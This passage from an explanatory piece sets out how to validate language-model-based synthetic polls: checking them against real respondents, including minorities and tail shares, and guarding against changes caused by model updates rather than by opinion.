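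The survey answers used to check a model must also come from real people. A synthetic poll that matches answers from a survey website anyone can join may only be matching answers generated by AI. Pew Research Center calculates that someone using five AI accounts to fill in paid surveys on such sites could earn $30,000 a month. Cheating on Pew's own panel, which recruits people at random and gives each a single account, would bring in about $22.

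A model that is accurate for a whole country may still be wrong about a minority, so its answers for that minority need to be checked against answers from the group's own members. A national sample of 1,000 people includes only about 50 members of a group that makes up 5% of the population. Even if those 50 are a random sample of the group, their answers have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. Researchers should therefore interview more of them and compare the disagreement within the group as well as its average. They should also count how many members reject the group's most common view, since these people are the first to disappear when a model flattens the group's opinions.

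**Measuring tails** suffers most from compression. The supplier should check the specific share the user needs, such as the share of people expecting inflation above 7%, against a human survey. A similar standard deviation isn't enough, because a few absurd answers can produce one without putting the right number of people above 7%. If the true share is about 16%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes nearly 1,300 people, slightly more than the SCE interviews each month. Anyone who needs this figure regularly should keep the human survey.

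Anyone using a model to track opinion over time has to separate changes in opinion from changes in the model. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt in April, June and July 2023. The June answers differed from April's by no more than chance would explain. By July, after OpenAI had updated the model, groups that had received a score of 0 in April averaged about 19. A poll using ChatGPT over those months would have shown hostility fading even if nobody's opinion had changed. A model's estimates can also stay exactly the same while opinion changes, as GPT-4o's estimate of Trump's favourability did throughout the 2024 campaign.

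Users should insist on a fixed model version and prompt. When the supplier has to change either, it should run the old and new versions on the same past survey and publish the difference. It should also show the model's results for periods after its training data ended, including at least one when opinion moved sharply, and compare them with a forecast of no change.
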